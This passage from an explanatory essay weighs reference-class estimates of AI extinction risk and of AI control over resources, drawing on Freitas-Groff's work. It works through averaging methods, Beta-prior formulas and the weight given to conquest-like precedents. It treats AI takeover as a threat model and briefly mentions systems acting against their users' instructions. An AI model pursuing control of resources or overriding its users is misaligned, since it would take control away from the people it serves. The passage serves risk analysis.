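| Governments and companies | | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 14% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 31% |
| Defects in cars, medicines and meat | 2.3% | |

None of the six consists of gains in humanity's own cognition. Governments and companies come closest, since they combine the minds of many people. But Freitas-Groff uses them only to estimate control of resources, and acknowledges that it is hard to separate what an organisation owns from what its members own. A tax-funded pension, for example, counts as government spending even though a citizen gets the money.

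Depending on how he chose and combined the estimates, the chance of extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between 0.03% and 4%. The expected share of resources under AI control ranged from 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% to 26%. He was surprised that the figures for resource control were so much higher. Humans have never gone extinct, but people and their organisations have repeatedly taken control of resources that others used before.

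Much of the gap between 0.03% and 4% comes from the method of averaging. The ordinary average of 5% and 0.01% is about 2.5%. Freitas-Groff also used the geometric mean of the odds, which is the square root of the two odds multiplied together. For the same pair, it gives about 0.2%. If one class is the right guide and the forecaster doesn't know which, the ordinary average is correct, because the total probability is each class's chance of being right multiplied by the risk it implies, summed over the classes. On that reasoning, his higher figure, about 4%, better summarizes his estimates.

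The AI's assumed speed also matters. For the extinctions that humans caused, he gave half the weight to the assumption that an AI acts at the pace of a biological species and would cause almost none within fifty years. He gave the other half to the assumption that an AI's effects depend on how much computing it does, so that it could have the full effect of human history in the same period. Someone sure of the second assumption would double these estimates.

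Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough and non-academic, and says he plays "a bit fast and loose" with his models. He chose which inventions would have looked threatening, and he gave most weight to the arrival of new species because he thought it was most informative. None of the statistical distributions he tried fit the data on AI accidents. He concludes that the historical record is compatible with a wide range of risks, including risks in the single or low double digits, and recommends his figures only as a starting point.

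His exercise is still somewhat useful. Among his main estimates, only the extinction of megafauna suggests a risk of human extinction well above 10%. So people who think extinction is more likely than not need either a reason to rely on that comparison or an argument that doesn't use reference classes. But people who consider the risk negligible have to explain why the more worrying classes deserve almost no weight.

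### What four cases can support

For earlier inventions, Freitas-Groff used a formula that also works for the four gains in human cognition. It starts from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, a standard way to represent knowing very little about a failure rate. In effect, the forecaster begins as if she had already seen half a failure and half a success. After *n* cases with *k* failures, the chance that the next case fails is

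(k + 0.5)/(n + 1)

If success means that humanity keeps control of its future, then printing, schooling, the growth of research and rising IQ scores count as four successes, and the formula gives a 0.5/5, or 10%, chance of failure next time. This treats the four as independent, although the earlier gains helped bring about the later ones. If they were all one long process, there is only one success, and the chance of failure rises to 0.5/2, or 25%.

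The cases are probably partly correlated. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two cases, *n* cases carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, four cases are equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones, and the chance of failure is 0.5/2.6, or about 19%.

The result is much worse if the standard is that the change leads to no mass violence. Printing fails because of its part in the wars of religion. Research probably fails too, since it produced the atomic bomb. Schooling is debatable, because it helped states prepare for war but was rarely the main cause of one.

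| Standard, and which cases fail it | Four independent cases | One linked process |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity keeps control: none | 10% | 25% |
| No mass violence: printing | 30% | 75% |
| No mass violence: printing and research | 50% | 75% |
| No mass violence: printing, research and schooling | 70% | 75% |

The first row would also change if the standard were that every society keeps control of its own future. The Aboriginal people of Tasmania lost that control, and if their fate counts as a failure of the class that includes research, the risk rises from 10% to 30%. The result for the spread of benefits depends on when the forecaster measures it, since printing fails after one century but passes after five.

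These percentages are less precise than they look, because they depend heavily on the starting assumption. Before seeing any cases, the formula gives a 50% chance of failure. A forecaster who instead starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely would get 17% after four independent successes and 33% after one. Both starting points are reasonable, and the historical record is too short to show which is better.

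This formula can give odd results. If Freitas-Groff had applied it to gains in human cognition, he would have got a 10% chance of extinction, higher than the average for any class in his table. Literacy and schooling are clearly not more alarming precedents than the extinction of the mammoths. The estimate is high only because there are so few cases to pull it down from 50%.

Freitas-Groff also calculated the highest failure rate that would still give the observed run of successes at least a 1% chance. For *n* successes, this limit is 1 − 0.01^(1/n). Four independent successes rule out only failure rates above 68%, and one rules out only rates above 99%. To bring the earlier formula's estimate down to 1%, a forecaster would need 49 independent gains in cognition that had all gone smoothly. History doesn't provide that many, and dividing the known cases more finely, such as by counting each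 country's schools separately, would mostly produce cases that depend on each other.

### Giving a rival class some weight

The forecaster also has to allow for the possibility that gains in human cognition are the wrong comparison. Let *w* be the chance that superhuman AI would behave more like a capability held by others. The combined risk is then

w × (risk in the rival class) + (1 − w) × (risk from past gains)

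We have no reliable figure for how often the weaker side loses control in the rival class, so we assume it happens in half of cases. About half of megafauna species died out, but that is a rough guide at best, because animals can lose control without dying out. Conquests are also an unreliable guide, because the known ones are mostly those that succeeded.

| Weight on the rival class | Risk of losing control, four independent gains | Risk of losing control, one linked process |
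|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 25% |
| 25% | 20% | 31% |
| 50% | 30% | 38% |
| 75% | 40% | 44% |

Giving conquests even a quarter of the weight doubles the risk in the first column. The weight matters less for the risk of mass violence, because the four gains already give about 50% if printing and research both count as failures. Conquests were usually violent, so including them would raise that figure.

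The choice of *w* therefore matters at least as much as anything in the record of past gains. Evidence about AI could settle it, but further research on literacy or IQ scores would not. If forecasters who work with an AI keep doing better than the same AI alone, *w* should be lower, because people would be gaining the capability themselves and could still check the results. *w* should be higher if people can only accept the AI's answers, and higher still if systems act against their users' instructions or a few companies keep the best systems to themselves.
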